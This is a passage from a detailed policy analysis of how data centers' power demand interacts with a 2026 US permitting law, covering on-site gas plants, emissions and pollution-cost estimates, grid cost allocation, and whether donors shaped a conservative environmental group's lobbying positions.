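Renewables have also survived the loss of federal subsidies better than many people expected. The 2025 tax law cut support for wind and solar, but the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University found that 74% of the new clean capacity expected between 2025 and 2035 under the more generous law before it would still go ahead. Much of that capacity needs a grid connection. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, an analysis by King, Bower and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that power plants and batteries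 totaling more than 2,000 gigawatts were waiting for a connection at the end of 2025, and that 85% of that capacity was renewables and storage. Some of those projects are speculative and would never open even with a quick connection.

### Why developers choose gas

Developers choose on-site gas mainly because they think it will be faster. A large data center may wait five to seven years to connect to the grid, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). The utility first has to study whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and the surge in requests has slowed these studies. Before the AI boom, nearly all American data centers used the grid, and Heatmap says it would have been crazy for a technology company to build its own power plant. On-site plants are still very expensive to run. But a finished data center without power earns nothing, so a developer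 may accept years of higher energy costs to open sooner.

Gas plants also face delays because manufacturers can't make enough combined-cycle turbines, which are efficient because they use waste heat to generate more electricity. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reports that developers are buying whatever else they can, including truck-mounted generators and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships. These machines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than combined-cycle turbines. Elon Musk's xAI ran turbines without permits near Memphis while it waited for a grid connection, and Pomerantz notes that the pollution hit mostly Black neighborhoods hardest.

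Permits can hold up on-site gas as well. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. Seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion deal to supply Microsoft with computing power depend on the plant opening in 2026, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. States usually issue these permits, so BAAJA is unlikely to solve the problem.

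### Announced, under construction and operating

Published totals for on-site gas differ by more than 100 gigawatts, largely because researchers count plants at different stages. A plant under construction is much more likely to open than one that has only been announced, which may not yet have land, permits, turbines or a customer. In November 2026, Heatmap counted more than 150 gigawatts announced, but only about 5 operating and another 16 under construction, together at most a seventh of the total.

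The 185 groups that opposed BAAJA cited a larger figure, 189 gigawatts. It matches the count by Martos (2026) of Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks fossil fuel projects. She includes plants that are under construction, in pre-construction or only announced, none of which was operating yet. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) covers an earlier count by the research firm BloombergNEF, and Thomas has published another for Cleanview.

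| Count | Date | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | March 2026 | Planned on-site gas worldwide, almost 90% of projects in the US | 114 GW |
| S&P Global | First quarter of 2026 | North American data centers planning any on-site power | 186 GW |
| Thomas | 2026 | 59 US data centers planning their own power | about 90 GW |
| Bird and colleagues | July 2026 | At least 74 US gas plants dedicated to data centers | 143 GW |
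| Martos | August 2026 | US gas for data centers, from announced to under construction | 189 GW |
| Heatmap | November 2026 | On-site gas announced in the US | more than 150 GW |

The S&P Global figure is almost the same as Martos's, but it measures the size of the data centers, some of which would get part of their power from the grid or from sources other than gas. The totals also depend on when they were counted. Martos found that US gas capacity planned for data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, and Cleanview's total rose from 56 gigawatts in *Bypassing the Grid* to about 90 in its later count.

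Developers almost certainly won't build all of it. Bird and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF forecast that all US data centers will need 106 gigawatts in 2035, far less than the 189 gigawatts of gas alone. Developers often pursue several projects but intend to build only one, which Thomas calls the "phantom project" phenomenon in a summary quoted by the American Public Power Association. Off-grid data centers also need spare turbines in case some break down, so their installed capacity exceeds what they use.

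More cautious estimates are much lower. S&P Global expects on-site plants to support 22 to 32 gigawatts of data center demand. Cleanview estimated that 13 gigawatts would be running by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant opened on time, and as little as 5 if many were late. Heatmap counts about 5 gigawatts already operating, so Cleanview's lower figure may be too low. Even 20 gigawatts, though a small part of the headline totals, would be a large new source of pollution.

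### Pollution from the gas plants

Bird and colleagues estimate that the 74 plants they found could emit 662 million tons (about 600 million metric tons) of greenhouse gases a year, more than Australia and roughly a tenth of US emissions. They took the figures from air permits where they could and estimated the rest. A permit gives a plant's "potential to emit", which assumes that it runs at its maximum allowed capacity all year. The total is therefore an upper limit for these plants, which may never open. It leaves out leaks from the pipelines and processing plants that would supply the gas, and most of the data centers' diesel backup generators.

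The largest plant, in Ohio, could emit 53 million tons a year, more than New York City. Stratos, the Utah project that Box Elder County's commissioners approved without public comment, could emit nearly 39 million. In West Texas, Amazon plans a gas-powered data center on 8,000 acres, and Chevron is building a gas plant for Microsoft about 30 miles away. Fortune (2026) reports that the two projects could together generate more than 10 gigawatts, enough for New York City on a hot summer day. Amazon is one of the ACC donors that Green named, and a gas plant this large is hard to reconcile with the ACC's advice to invest in clean power.

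According to *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, BAAJA's Democratic sponsors, Senators Whitehouse and Heinrich, joined the Maryland senator early in 2026 in asking eight AI companies why they were relying on gas at twelve planned data centers. The three warned that gas can be as bad for the climate as coal if enough methane, its main ingredient and a strong greenhouse gas, leaks on the way to the plant. Months later, Whitehouse and Heinrich agreed to easier pipeline rules in exchange for more transmission.

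### What the pollution costs

The most detailed estimate of the damage comes from *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper puts the cost of air pollution and greenhouse gases from generating data centers' electricity at $24.6 billion in 2025.

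He estimated the electricity use of about 2,800 operating data centers from each one's power capacity and efficiency, assuming that it ran at 55% of capacity. The total came to 251 terawatt-hours, between 5% and 6% of the electricity generated in the country. He then multiplied each data center's use by the average pollution per megawatt-hour in its part of the grid. He used an air pollution model called AP4 to estimate how the emissions changed the level of fine particles in every county and how many people would die early as a result.

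Muller valued each early death at about $10 million, the figure the EPA had used, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. He valued the worldwide harm over time from one more ton of carbon dioxide, called the "social cost of carbon," at about $190. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of his total and local air pollution for $4.6 billion, which implies about 450 early deaths a year from that pollution.

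The total depends heavily on the price of carbon, and falls to $9.9 billion with an older value of $50 a ton. It rises to $33.6 billion if data centers run at 75% of capacity instead of 55%. Data centers and their customers cause an average of $101 in damage per megawatt-hour, which electricity bills don't include. American businesses typically pay $134 for a megawatt-hour.

Muller attributes only about $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion in damage to AI, based on a 2025 estimate that AI used 15% of data centers' energy. That share has probably grown. Cryptocurrency mining causes a quarter of the damage, and many of the other data centers run ordinary websites and business software. Muller also calculates that if AI raised the country's economic output by just 0.5%, AI's share of the damage would equal 2.4% of the gain. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the pollution alone outweighs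 AI's benefits to the country, though the people who profit from AI are often not the ones who breathe the pollution.

Muller leaves out many effects, including nonfatal illnesses, noise, methane leaks, and effects on water and land. His use of average pollution rates may also make new data centers look cleaner than they are. When demand rises, the extra power often comes from gas or coal plants that can increase their output, because wind and solar farms already produce all they can. He estimates that the data centers planned in late 2025 would cause another $20.8 billion of damage a year, a third of it from Virginia, but he again assumes they would use average grid power.

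On-site gas would change that estimate only modestly. Pomerantz argues that an off-grid data center runs entirely on gas, while the grid gets only about 40% of its power from gas. But some of the grid's other power comes from coal, which emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for each unit of electricity. Muller's figures imply that the power data centers took from the grid caused about 0.42 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The plants on the Environmental Integrity Project's list would emit about 0.48, or 15% more. The gap would grow over time, because the grid gets cleaner as new wind and solar farms join it, while a gas plant that opens in 2027 could still be burning gas in the 2050s.

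### Does the law raise or lower emissions?

BAAJA could raise or lower emissions. Making transmission lines easier to build helps wind and solar farms reach customers and gives data centers a reason to return to the grid, but making pipelines easier to build makes on-site gas more practical. Transmission lines probably stand to benefit more, since King and colleagues found that a full environmental impact statement took a median of 34 months for transmission lines and 15 for pipelines. Heatmap also judges that the law gives the grid more new support than it gives pipelines. But the law makes data centers pay more to use the grid and doesn't stop them from building gas plants.

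Four groups have modeled how the law would change emissions. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) compares its own results with those of the other three. The figures below are in millions of metric tons a year, relative to a future without BAAJA.

| Model | What it covers | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Whole economy | 5–148 lower in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | Power sector | 50–175 lower in 2040 |
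| Greenline Insights and C2ES | Power sector | 173 lower in 2035 |
| NRDC, low case | Power sector | 54 lower in 2038, 33 lower in 2050 |
| NRDC, high case | Power sector | 30 higher in 2038, 165 higher in 2050 |

The reductions come mostly from a larger grid. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* estimates that the law would make total transmission capacity 30% higher by 2041 than it would otherwise be, and more than double capacity between regions. Clean power could then travel further and replace power from dirtier plants. King and colleagues, who also modeled the pipeline rules, found that the law would add between 17 and 249 gigawatts of clean capacity by 2040 and raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8% to 15%. Other countries would burn that gas, so U.S. totals would leave out most of the resulting emissions.

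Ben King said his results were a better guide to the direction of change than to its exact size (Heatmap News, *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions*, 2026). He and his colleagues modeled only some provisions of the September text. Resources for the Future also studied the bill before the November revisions. C2ES, which worked on the third model, has a political arm that supported BAAJA.

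NRDC wanted to support a permitting bill but said the Senate had ignored most of NRDC's proposed fixes. It objects that the other three models count progress that might have happened anyway as an effect of BAAJA. Order No. 1920, a federal rule that BAAJA writes into law, already requires regional transmission planning. NRDC also doubts that the Trump administration will stop blocking wind farms because of a statute.

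NRDC's high case combines cheaper gas, more demand from data centers and continued obstruction of clean energy until 2028. These could all happen without BAAJA, and NRDC did not run the same assumptions without the law, so its figure of 165 million extra tons in 2050 doesn't isolate the law's effect. NRDC acknowledges this and calls the case a bound on the likely outcomes.

The main dispute is over whether BAAJA would increase demand for electricity. The models that predict lower emissions generally assume that Americans would use the same amount with or without the law. Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, finds this implausible in *Why I don't believe BAAJA would reduce emissions* (2026), because a law that makes power cheaper and easier to get should attract more data centers. He also estimates that the law would add about 100 million metric tons of emissions a year outside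 the power sector, from methane leaks and from factories and homes that burn more gas, which would cancel out a typical estimate of the savings.

Kircher illustrates his point about demand with an example in which BAAJA raises electricity use by up to 2.5% and clean generation by up to 5%. Because clean power supplies less than half of electricity to begin with, the increase covers only 90% of the extra demand. Gas supplies the rest, and emissions rise slightly. But Kircher chose those numbers, and a small change can reverse the result. If demand rose by 2% and clean power still grew by 5%, emissions would fall.

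He is right that the models should let demand change, so their larger estimates of emissions savings are doubtful. But the model by King and colleagues covers the whole economy and includes pipelines, which answers part of his objection. Its lowest estimate of the savings is close to zero. The law will most likely reduce American emissions a little or leave them about the same. Oil Change International's *BAAJA's Epic Climate Fail* (2026) argues that a slight reduction "does nothing to end the climate crisis". That is a good reason to want a stronger climate law, but not evidence that this one makes things worse.

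Gas plants already operating or under construction could emit nearly as much as the law might save. Heatmap counts 21 gigawatts of these plants. Running at full capacity, and at the average emission rate of the plants the Environmental Integrity Project examined, they would release nearly 90 million metric tons a year. A typical estimate of BAAJA's emissions savings is about 100 million, and those savings depend on transmission lines that don't exist yet.

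### Water and land

Data centers and some power plants need cooling water. The effect depends on how much water a place has to spare, so national totals don't show most of the problem. By the upper estimate, Stratos in Utah would use enough water each year to cover its whole site more than a foot deep. BAAJA requires data centers to report their energy use to the federal government, but Heatmap notes that it does not try to reduce their water use. Good public data on their environmental effects remain scarce.

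Clean power can need far more land than gas. Amazon's West Texas site covers 8,000 acres, including the data center, for about 7.6 gigawatts of gas power. A solar farm takes roughly 5 to 10 acres per megawatt and averages about a quarter of its maximum output, so it would need well over 100,000 acres to generate as much electricity. Much of that could be desert or grazing land, but a group that wants to protect farmland has reason to prefer nuclear and geothermal, which need much less space.

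### Would the ACC's advice reduce the harm?

If every developer followed the ACC's advice to invest in clean power, most of the damage Muller measured would disappear. But developers don't have to follow it, and the sources the ACC favors most are the slowest to build. A developer could promise to buy nuclear power in 2035 and burn gas until then, exposing neighbors to the exhaust. Clean electricity also doesn't guarantee that a data center will use less water or make less noise.

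Some states have turned similar goals into law. Michigan gives large data centers a generous sales tax exemption only if they get 90% of their energy from clean sources within six years, ABC News reports. Minnesota and Oregon have told regulators to make sure that data centers' power supply fits the states' emissions targets. Michigan's approach should be the easiest for a conservative group to support, because a developer who prefers gas can still build without the tax break.

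Bird and colleagues would prefer wind, solar and batteries, but they also suggest minimum standards for any gas plants that are built. Developers would have to use efficient combined-cycle turbines and water-saving equipment, and they could not build where water is already short. These rules would reduce the harm sooner than promised nuclear power would. But developers want power quickly, and the rules would make some wait longer because combined-cycle turbines are in short supply.

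## Who pays for the electricity and the grid?

Under BAAJA, large data centers will pay more for the grid than any other kind of customer. That makes this part of the law hard to call a favor to the industry. But its firm federal rules cover only transmission, about 15% of a typical electricity bill, and a developer with an on-site gas plant can avoid much of the cost. Congress may also soon exempt some data centers.

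### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

Customers of a regulated utility pay rates that regulators set to cover its costs plus a profit on what it has built. A new data center increases that total, but it also buys a lot of electricity, so the utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales.

Suppose a utility has costs of $3 billion a year and sells 30 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average of 10 cents each. A large data center then buys another 3 billion kilowatt-hours. The average falls to about 9.5 cents if serving the data center costs the utility $150 million, and rises to about 10.5 cents if it costs $450 million. The average is more likely to fall where the grid has spare capacity and to rise where the utility has to add capacity.

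Utilities often recover the cost of new high-voltage lines from all their transmission customers, even when one data center made the lines necessary. The California utility PG&E proposed to do this, according to Legal Planet's *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share* (2026). Advocacy groups want PG&E to charge the data centers instead. Developers could still get money back if the upgrades turned out to help other customers.

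Data centers can also raise prices for people who live far from any new line. In a regional wholesale market, the operator uses the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price paid to all of them. When supply is tight, the next plant may be much more expensive. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., also pays plants in advance to be available. The main price for this commitment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, found that growing demand, mostly from data centers, contributed to the increase.

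The third risk is that a utility builds equipment for a data center that closes early or never opens, leaving everyone else to pay for what goes unused. An analysis from the California State Assembly calls exaggerated or duplicate requests for power "ghost load". Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the U.S. Energy Department has urged PJM to track which projects open, shrink or fail, so that the customers responsible pay for any new power plants.

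### What has happened to bills so far

Data centers have not raised rates everywhere. E3 points out that some of the largest rate increases came alongside falling demand, and that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found similar results, except in the PJM region. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) reports that rates in North Dakota fell by nearly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, which would save an average American home about $105 a year. The law firm says data center demand was reportedly responsible for at least part of the decrease. The California analysis found no effect on rates there so far, but warned that this might not last.

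A Georgia Tech working paper, also cited by E3, found a small average increase in rates across a group of U.S. counties after their first data center arrived. E3 thinks more research is needed to determine how today's much larger clusters of data centers affect rates.

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM. Utilities there have passed more than $4.3 billion in data center connection costs on to ordinary customers, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists report summarized in Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*. Spread evenly, that is about $64 for each person in the region, before interest. Data centers had to pay for their own connections in only 5% of the projects. The $4.3 billion overstates the net cost, because data centers also pay transmission charges once they open.

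Officials in the region have been trying to change who pays. Maryland's ratepayer advocate complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that customers were paying for data center power lines that did not benefit them (Howland (2026), *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). The commission then issued an order on large customers in PJM, but advocates from five states said it failed to settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland (2026), *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

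PJM probably shows better than North Dakota what happens when many data centers are built faster than the power plants and lines needed to supply them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a Rhodium Group analysis in which growth in data center demand to 2030 would raise the total cost of the electricity system by roughly 15%. Households could still avoid most of that increase if regulators made the data centers pay for it.

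### A $300 million upgrade

Suppose a utility with 1.5 million customers has to spend $300 million on lines and substations for one data center. If all customers share the cost equally, each pays $200 before interest. If the utility recovers the money over 30 years at 7% interest, each pays about $16 a year, or $484 in all.

Suppose also that the data center, once open, covers the cost of its own power and pays another $15 million a year toward the rest of the grid, reducing what everyone else pays. The table shows how each customer's yearly bill would change in this hypothetical case.

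| Who pays for the upgrade | Data center opens | Developer cancels after the utility has built |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | $6 more | $16 more |
| The developer, upfront | $10 less | No change |

Upfront payment therefore matters most when a project fails. A developer that promised to pay over 30 years might go bankrupt in the second year, but a utility paid upfront would already have the money. If the developer canceled halfway through construction, the utility could keep enough to cover what it had spent and return the rest.

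In the podcast episode *How will data centers pay for power?*, the energy policy specialist Travis Kavulla calls prepayment the most direct way to protect existing customers. Utilities have a reason to dislike it, because they earn their profits on the money they invest, and a line that the developer has already paid for adds nothing to their earnings. Many eastern utilities instead ask developers for a financial commitment based on average costs. Kavulla thinks much less of this approach because it charges some projects too much and others too little.

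Prepaying for a power line also does not prevent higher wholesale prices. As a remedy, Kavulla proposes that data centers bring their own power supply or pay other customers to be flexible about when they use electricity.

### What BAAJA requires

BAAJA's special rules apply to AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Developers have to pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need. Utilities also have to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies. Heatmap calls these the toughest electricity rules Congress has ever enacted for any type of customer.

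Federal law generally forbids utilities to charge similar customers different rates without a good reason. A few data centers in PJM did pay for their own connections, so Heatmap's claim that it has been illegal for hyperscalers to shield other customers from higher bills, as many had promised to do, seems too sweeping. BAAJA gives utilities much clearer authority to charge data centers more.

States and utilities can write their own stricter rules. Heatmap gives the example of auctioning spare grid capacity to data centers, instead of allotting it first come, first served, and using the proceeds to cut household bills. Data centers must also report their energy use to the federal government. Reporting was voluntary until now, and the change should help regulators tell real demand from ghost load. *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from Evergreen Action, a climate group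 that supported the bill, adds that local governments will get federal technical help evaluating proposed data centers.

The main weakness is that these firm rules cover little of the electricity bill. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, point out that the binding federal instructions concern transmission. For the other 85% of a typical bill, which includes power plants and local wires, the law mostly offers states voluntary steps. Kircher and Cha warn that households will be protected only as well as their state regulators protect them, and that utilities have a lot of influence over many of these regulators.

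In July 2026, a House committee advanced a broader but weaker bill. It only directed state regulators to consider making customers of 100 megawatts or more pay for the power plants and local wires they need, as well as transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. Senator Heinrich, whose own earlier bill covered only transmission, blocked a House-passed bill on the subject in September because he thought it did not go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026)). Because states regulate most of the costs other than transmission, Heinrich's approach protects people against a smaller cost, but with a rule that utilities cannot ignore.

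BAAJA will take time to work. It gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission many new tasks at once, and the commission now has to decide which to do first, according to McCarthy (2026) in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*.

### The White House pledge

Technology companies had already promised to protect other customers. The Trump administration announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026, according to a resolution submitted in the U.S. Senate (2026). Seven large AI companies joined it. American Affairs, the journal that co-hosted the ACC's first energy summit, praised the pledge for trying to protect existing customers while letting the power industry grow. In July, as Congress worked on its own rules, the White House expanded the pledge (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*), and Trump announced 200 more signatories.

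The pledge is voluntary, so a customer whose bill goes up cannot use it to make a company pay. BAAJA turns part of the pledge into law. Earthjustice calls the pledge unenforceable and says state regulators would have to back it with binding rules, such as special rates for data centers.

Earthjustice cites Louisiana, where the utility Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants for Meta's second large data center in Richland Parish. Meta's president and Entergy's chief executive both attended the July announcement. At the time, Meta was challenging a judge's order to hand over information about the project, including how much of its cost would fall on other customers. Earthjustice represents two of the groups that asked for the information, so this is one side's account of an ongoing dispute. Meta may have legitimate business secrets to protect, and it may yet pay every cost it creates,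 but the public can't check whether a company is keeping this promise without knowing what the project costs.

### How much money is involved

Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under BAAJA, $35 billion more than they might pay under current policy. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, supported the work. Edwards reports that Heinrich's office cites the estimate and says it covers the next decade.

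The extra $35 billion, spread evenly over ten years and roughly 160 million U.S. electricity customers, comes to about $22 per customer a year, or less than $2 a month. The savings would probably be larger in places with many data centers. The total also depends on how much new demand connects to the grid, because a data center that never connects pays no transmission charges.

BAAJA could also lower bills by making it easier to build transmission lines. Kircher and Cha cite estimates by Resources for the Future and Rhodium that the whole law would save households $3 to $6 a month, though not for years. They doubt that people would notice savings this small among the usual changes from weather and inflation. That is a fair criticism of a law with "affordability" in its name, though saving up to $72 a year would still be worthwhile.

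The new rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise developers' overall project costs by 10%, according to a Rhodium analysis cited by Heatmap. These figures imply that energy is now only about a tenth of a project's cost.

Rhodium's figure is hard to reconcile with the Grid Strategies estimate, in which data centers' transmission payments rise from $20 billion to $55 billion, or 2.75 times as much. If transmission is 15% of their electricity costs, as it is for a typical customer, this would raise those costs by about 26%, well short of doubling them, and the cost of a project by about 3%. Transmission may be a larger share for data centers, which often use little of the local network, and states may add stricter rules. But doubling looks more like the upper end of the possible range than the likely result.

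### Are these rules a favor to the industry?

BAAJA's ratepayer rules require the data center industry to pay $35 billion more for the same service, and even R Street, which supported the bill, thought the charges were too high. Edwards quotes Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International calling BAAJA "a massive giveaway to the data center industry", but that description is wrong for the ratepayer rules taken by themselves.

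The rules alone don't determine whether the law as a whole helps the industry, because a developer might be willing to pay 10% more to open a data center a year sooner. A company could therefore support BAAJA out of self-interest even if the law saves its neighbors money.

A second bill, S. 5848, looks more like a favor. It would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or related services from paying for some grid upgrades. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 3 December, the day Trump signed BAAJA, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026). A draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), criticizes the Senate for acting "with no debate and no vote". Johnson expected the House to vote around 8 December, with a two-thirds majority needed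 to pass the bill.

It is unclear how many data centers would qualify. The exemption may have been meant for buildings that house telephone and internet equipment, which have little in common with a gigawatt AI campus. But in an analysis quoted by Johnson, Earthjustice warns that it could also cover cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and companies that run AI models for users, including the providers of ChatGPT and Claude, though it calls the effect uncertain. Goggin and colleagues published their estimate before the exemption passed the Senate, so if Earthjustice's broad reading is right, much of the extra $35 billion could disappear.

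### The way out through on-site gas

Developers that stay off the grid don't need an exemption. Kircher and Cha argue that the new charges could push developers toward on-site gas plants, which BAAJA still allows. This incentive grows as the law does more to protect electricity customers.

Evergreen Action expects developers to return to the grid once new lines let them get power sooner. Developers already pay extra for on-site power to save time, so speed seems to matter more to them than price. But the new charges will start to affect them before most of the new lines open, so on-site gas may look even better for the next few years.

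Neighbors of an off-grid data center don't have to pay for new power lines to serve it, but it can still raise their bills. It competes for the gas that heats many homes and fuels many of the grid's power plants. Gas utilities may also spread the cost of extending pipelines to data centers over all their customers. BAAJA's ratepayer rules cover only electricity, so they don't protect customers from either cost.

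## Do donors or members explain the group's position?

The ACC backed natural gas, nuclear power and faster permits years before it took up data centers, so AI money is a poor explanation for most of its 2026 lobbying. Its support for data centers is newer, and may reflect the influence of donors, the jump in demand for power, or the group's closeness to the Trump administration. There is little sign that its members asked for it.

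### What each explanation predicts

If donors changed the ACC's view, its positions should have moved toward their interests after they gave, and some of the new positions should be hard to reconcile with the old ones. If donors chose a group that already agreed with them, its positions should predate the gifts and have changed little since, while the money paid for more events, reports and lobbying. If the ACC follows its members, there should be evidence that they asked for a position before the leaders adopted it, such as a survey, a vote or a campaign by local chapters.

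These explanations can overlap. A donor can influence which positions a group works on without changing the positions themselves, because a group with ten priorities and money for three will tend to work on the three that someone funds. This influence is hard to detect because the group's stated positions stay the same.

The ACC may also follow Republican leaders. After Trump's election, the American Conservation Coalition (2024) promised an "America-First climate strategy", and in its May 2025 comments to Zeldin it tied its Energy Star proposal to the priorities of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. But it has disagreed with the administration. While the Energy Department was taking comments in September 2025 on a draft report that played down the harm from greenhouse gases, the American Conservation Coalition (2025) urged officials to see "the opportunity to lower emissions".

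### The ACC's positions since 2017

The group introduced itself in a 2017 Townhall opinion article, *Conservatives Must Engage on Environmental Issues*. The article called for an "all-of-the-above energy plan" and for reform of the Endangered Species Act, complaining that only 1% of listed species had recovered. BAAJA, written nine years later, includes changes to how agencies apply that act. According to InfluenceWatch, the ACC's early platform also supported nuclear power and described natural gas as a "transition fuel" away from coal and oil.

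In April 2020 the ACC published the American Climate Contract, its answer to the Green New Deal. The contract called for more nuclear power, pipelines and natural gas exports, along with battery storage and carbon capture, Grist reported. It also called for "regulatory streamlining", according to Inside Climate News' *Some Young Republicans Embrace a Slower, Gentler Brand of Climate Activism*. Jamie Henn, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, told Grist that some of the ideas were good but that building more pipelines was a "really terrible" one. The National Wildlife Federation endorsed the contract, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Releases The American Climate Contract* (2020). In 2026 the federation strongly opposed BAAJA.

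The closest match to BAAJA is ACC Action's *Common Ground Climate Agenda for the 118th Congress*, from January 2023. ACC Action wanted a one-year deadline for environmental assessments, a two-year deadline for full impact statements, more categorical exclusions, and limits on lawsuits from groups that had not commented on a review. It also proposed giving opponents 60 days to sue, compared with 150 days in BAAJA. The agenda does not mention AI or data centers. ACC Action also asked the government to "adequately staff permitting offices", which many of BAAJA's opponents also want.

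ACC Action (2025) updated its proposals that November. Barnard named transmission lines, pipelines, geothermal wells and liquefied natural gas export terminals as projects that Congress should unblock. The group said its proposals on lawsuits drew on the SPEED Act, which makes it more likely that this was the second bill in Green's lobbying total.

The table sets these positions beside the funding and sponsorship that can be dated.

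| Date | Position | Money with a known date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | All-of-the-above energy, Endangered Species Act reform, a price on carbon | – |
| August 2018 | Argues against a carbon tax bill | Hewlett Foundation, $100,000 over two years; National Audubon Society, $10,000 |
| April 2020 | Nuclear, pipelines, gas exports, "regulatory streamlining" | – |
| January 2023 | Deadlines for reviews, 60-day limit on lawsuits, easier nuclear licensing | Hewlett, $100,000; Rockefeller Foundation, $215,000 (both during 2023) |
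| November 2024 | "Cleaner American oil and gas", nuclear, wind, solar | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $1.5 million over 2023–2024 |
| May 2025 | More power for AI from every source, narrower NEPA reviews | Continental Resources sponsors the Powering AI conference where the ACC announces its tour (April) |
| November 2025 | Pipelines, gas export terminals, transmission, geothermal | Oklo and The Nuclear Company sponsor the ACC's member summit (August) |
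| June–September 2026 | Advice to data center developers, plan for rural sites | Ascent Resources sponsors the Ohio State event (April) |
| October 2026 | Urges Congress to pass BAAJA | – |

The gifts from Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental are missing because the ACC's public filings don't give their dates. Anthropic's must have come in 2021 or later, because the company was founded that year, so it had nothing to do with the positions of 2017 or 2020. Anthropic was still a small start-up when ACC Action published its 2023 agenda.

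Fossil fuel money is harder to rule out. ExxonMobil and Continental both existed long before the ACC, and Inside Climate News reported that natural gas lobbyists were among the supporters of the 2020 contract, though supporting it did not necessarily mean paying for it. The ACC has also depended on a few large donors from the start. The Capital Research Center, which runs InfluenceWatch, obtained a redacted list of the ACC's 2018 contributions. Three unnamed donors gave $90,000, $60,000 and $50,000, which together made up 89% of what the group raised that year. Some, all or none of them may have been energy companies.

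The ACC's clearest reversal was on carbon pricing, which it supported at its launch and argued against within a year. Its known funders in 2018 were Hewlett and Audubon, and neither had an obvious reason to want that change. The three unnamed donors may have had one, but the ACC would also have had its own reason if it had learned, as a new group, how little Republicans like carbon taxes.

The ACC's board in 2018 included James Connaughton, the chief executive of Nautilus Data Technologies, a company that builds floating data centers. He had also chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality under George W. Bush, which could by itself explain why a conservative environmental group wanted him on its board. The ACC did not take up data centers as a cause until years later.

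### What changed in 2025

In the spring of 2025 the ACC began to present its old proposals as a way to power AI. It had not previously opposed data centers, so it was taking up a new subject rather than changing its mind. The timing fits all the explanations, because by then AI companies had money to give, utilities expected electricity demand to surge, and the administration had made AI a priority.

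Similar groups that did not receive gifts from Amazon and Anthropic mostly take the same position as the ACC, which is weak evidence that the gifts don't explain it. Nick Loris told Heatmap that much of the "eco-right" shares the ACC's view of data centers. The House Natural Resources Committee's list of SPEED Act supporters includes ClearPath Action, ConservAmerica, C3 Solutions and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions. However, these groups may have corporate donors of their own. The list also includes Continental Resources and the Data Center Coalition, an industry association.

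The group's support for BAAJA is also weak evidence of AI industry influence because the bill covers much more than data centers. Heatmap notes that it makes transmission lines, pipelines and public transit easier to build, although opponents "fixated" on data centers. Given what ACC Action had asked for in 2023, the group's support was unsurprising.

Money probably affects what the ACC talks about more than the positions it takes. The American Conservation Coalition (2025) thanked nine sponsors for its summit in a Tennessee state park that August. One was The Nuclear Company, whose Jonathan Webb spoke on the first evening, before a promotional film about nuclear power. The ACC had favored nuclear since its early days, but the sponsor still got an evening with the group's most committed members. Speakers also came from the geothermal company Fervo and from Howard Energy Partners, neither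 of which was a listed sponsor, so companies didn't have to sponsor the summit to speak there. None of the four corporate donors that Green names sponsored the summit, and the ACC's account of the three days does not mention data centers.

A better test would be an issue on which a donor's interests clash with the ACC's principles. The ACC's advice to avoid farmland and buy clean power could cost Amazon money, but Amazon can ignore it. S. 5848, which would exempt some data centers from paying for grid upgrades, would be a stronger test. A group that believes in competitive markets should have doubts about a special exemption, and Earthjustice thinks companies such as Anthropic could benefit from it.

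### Research on corporate giving

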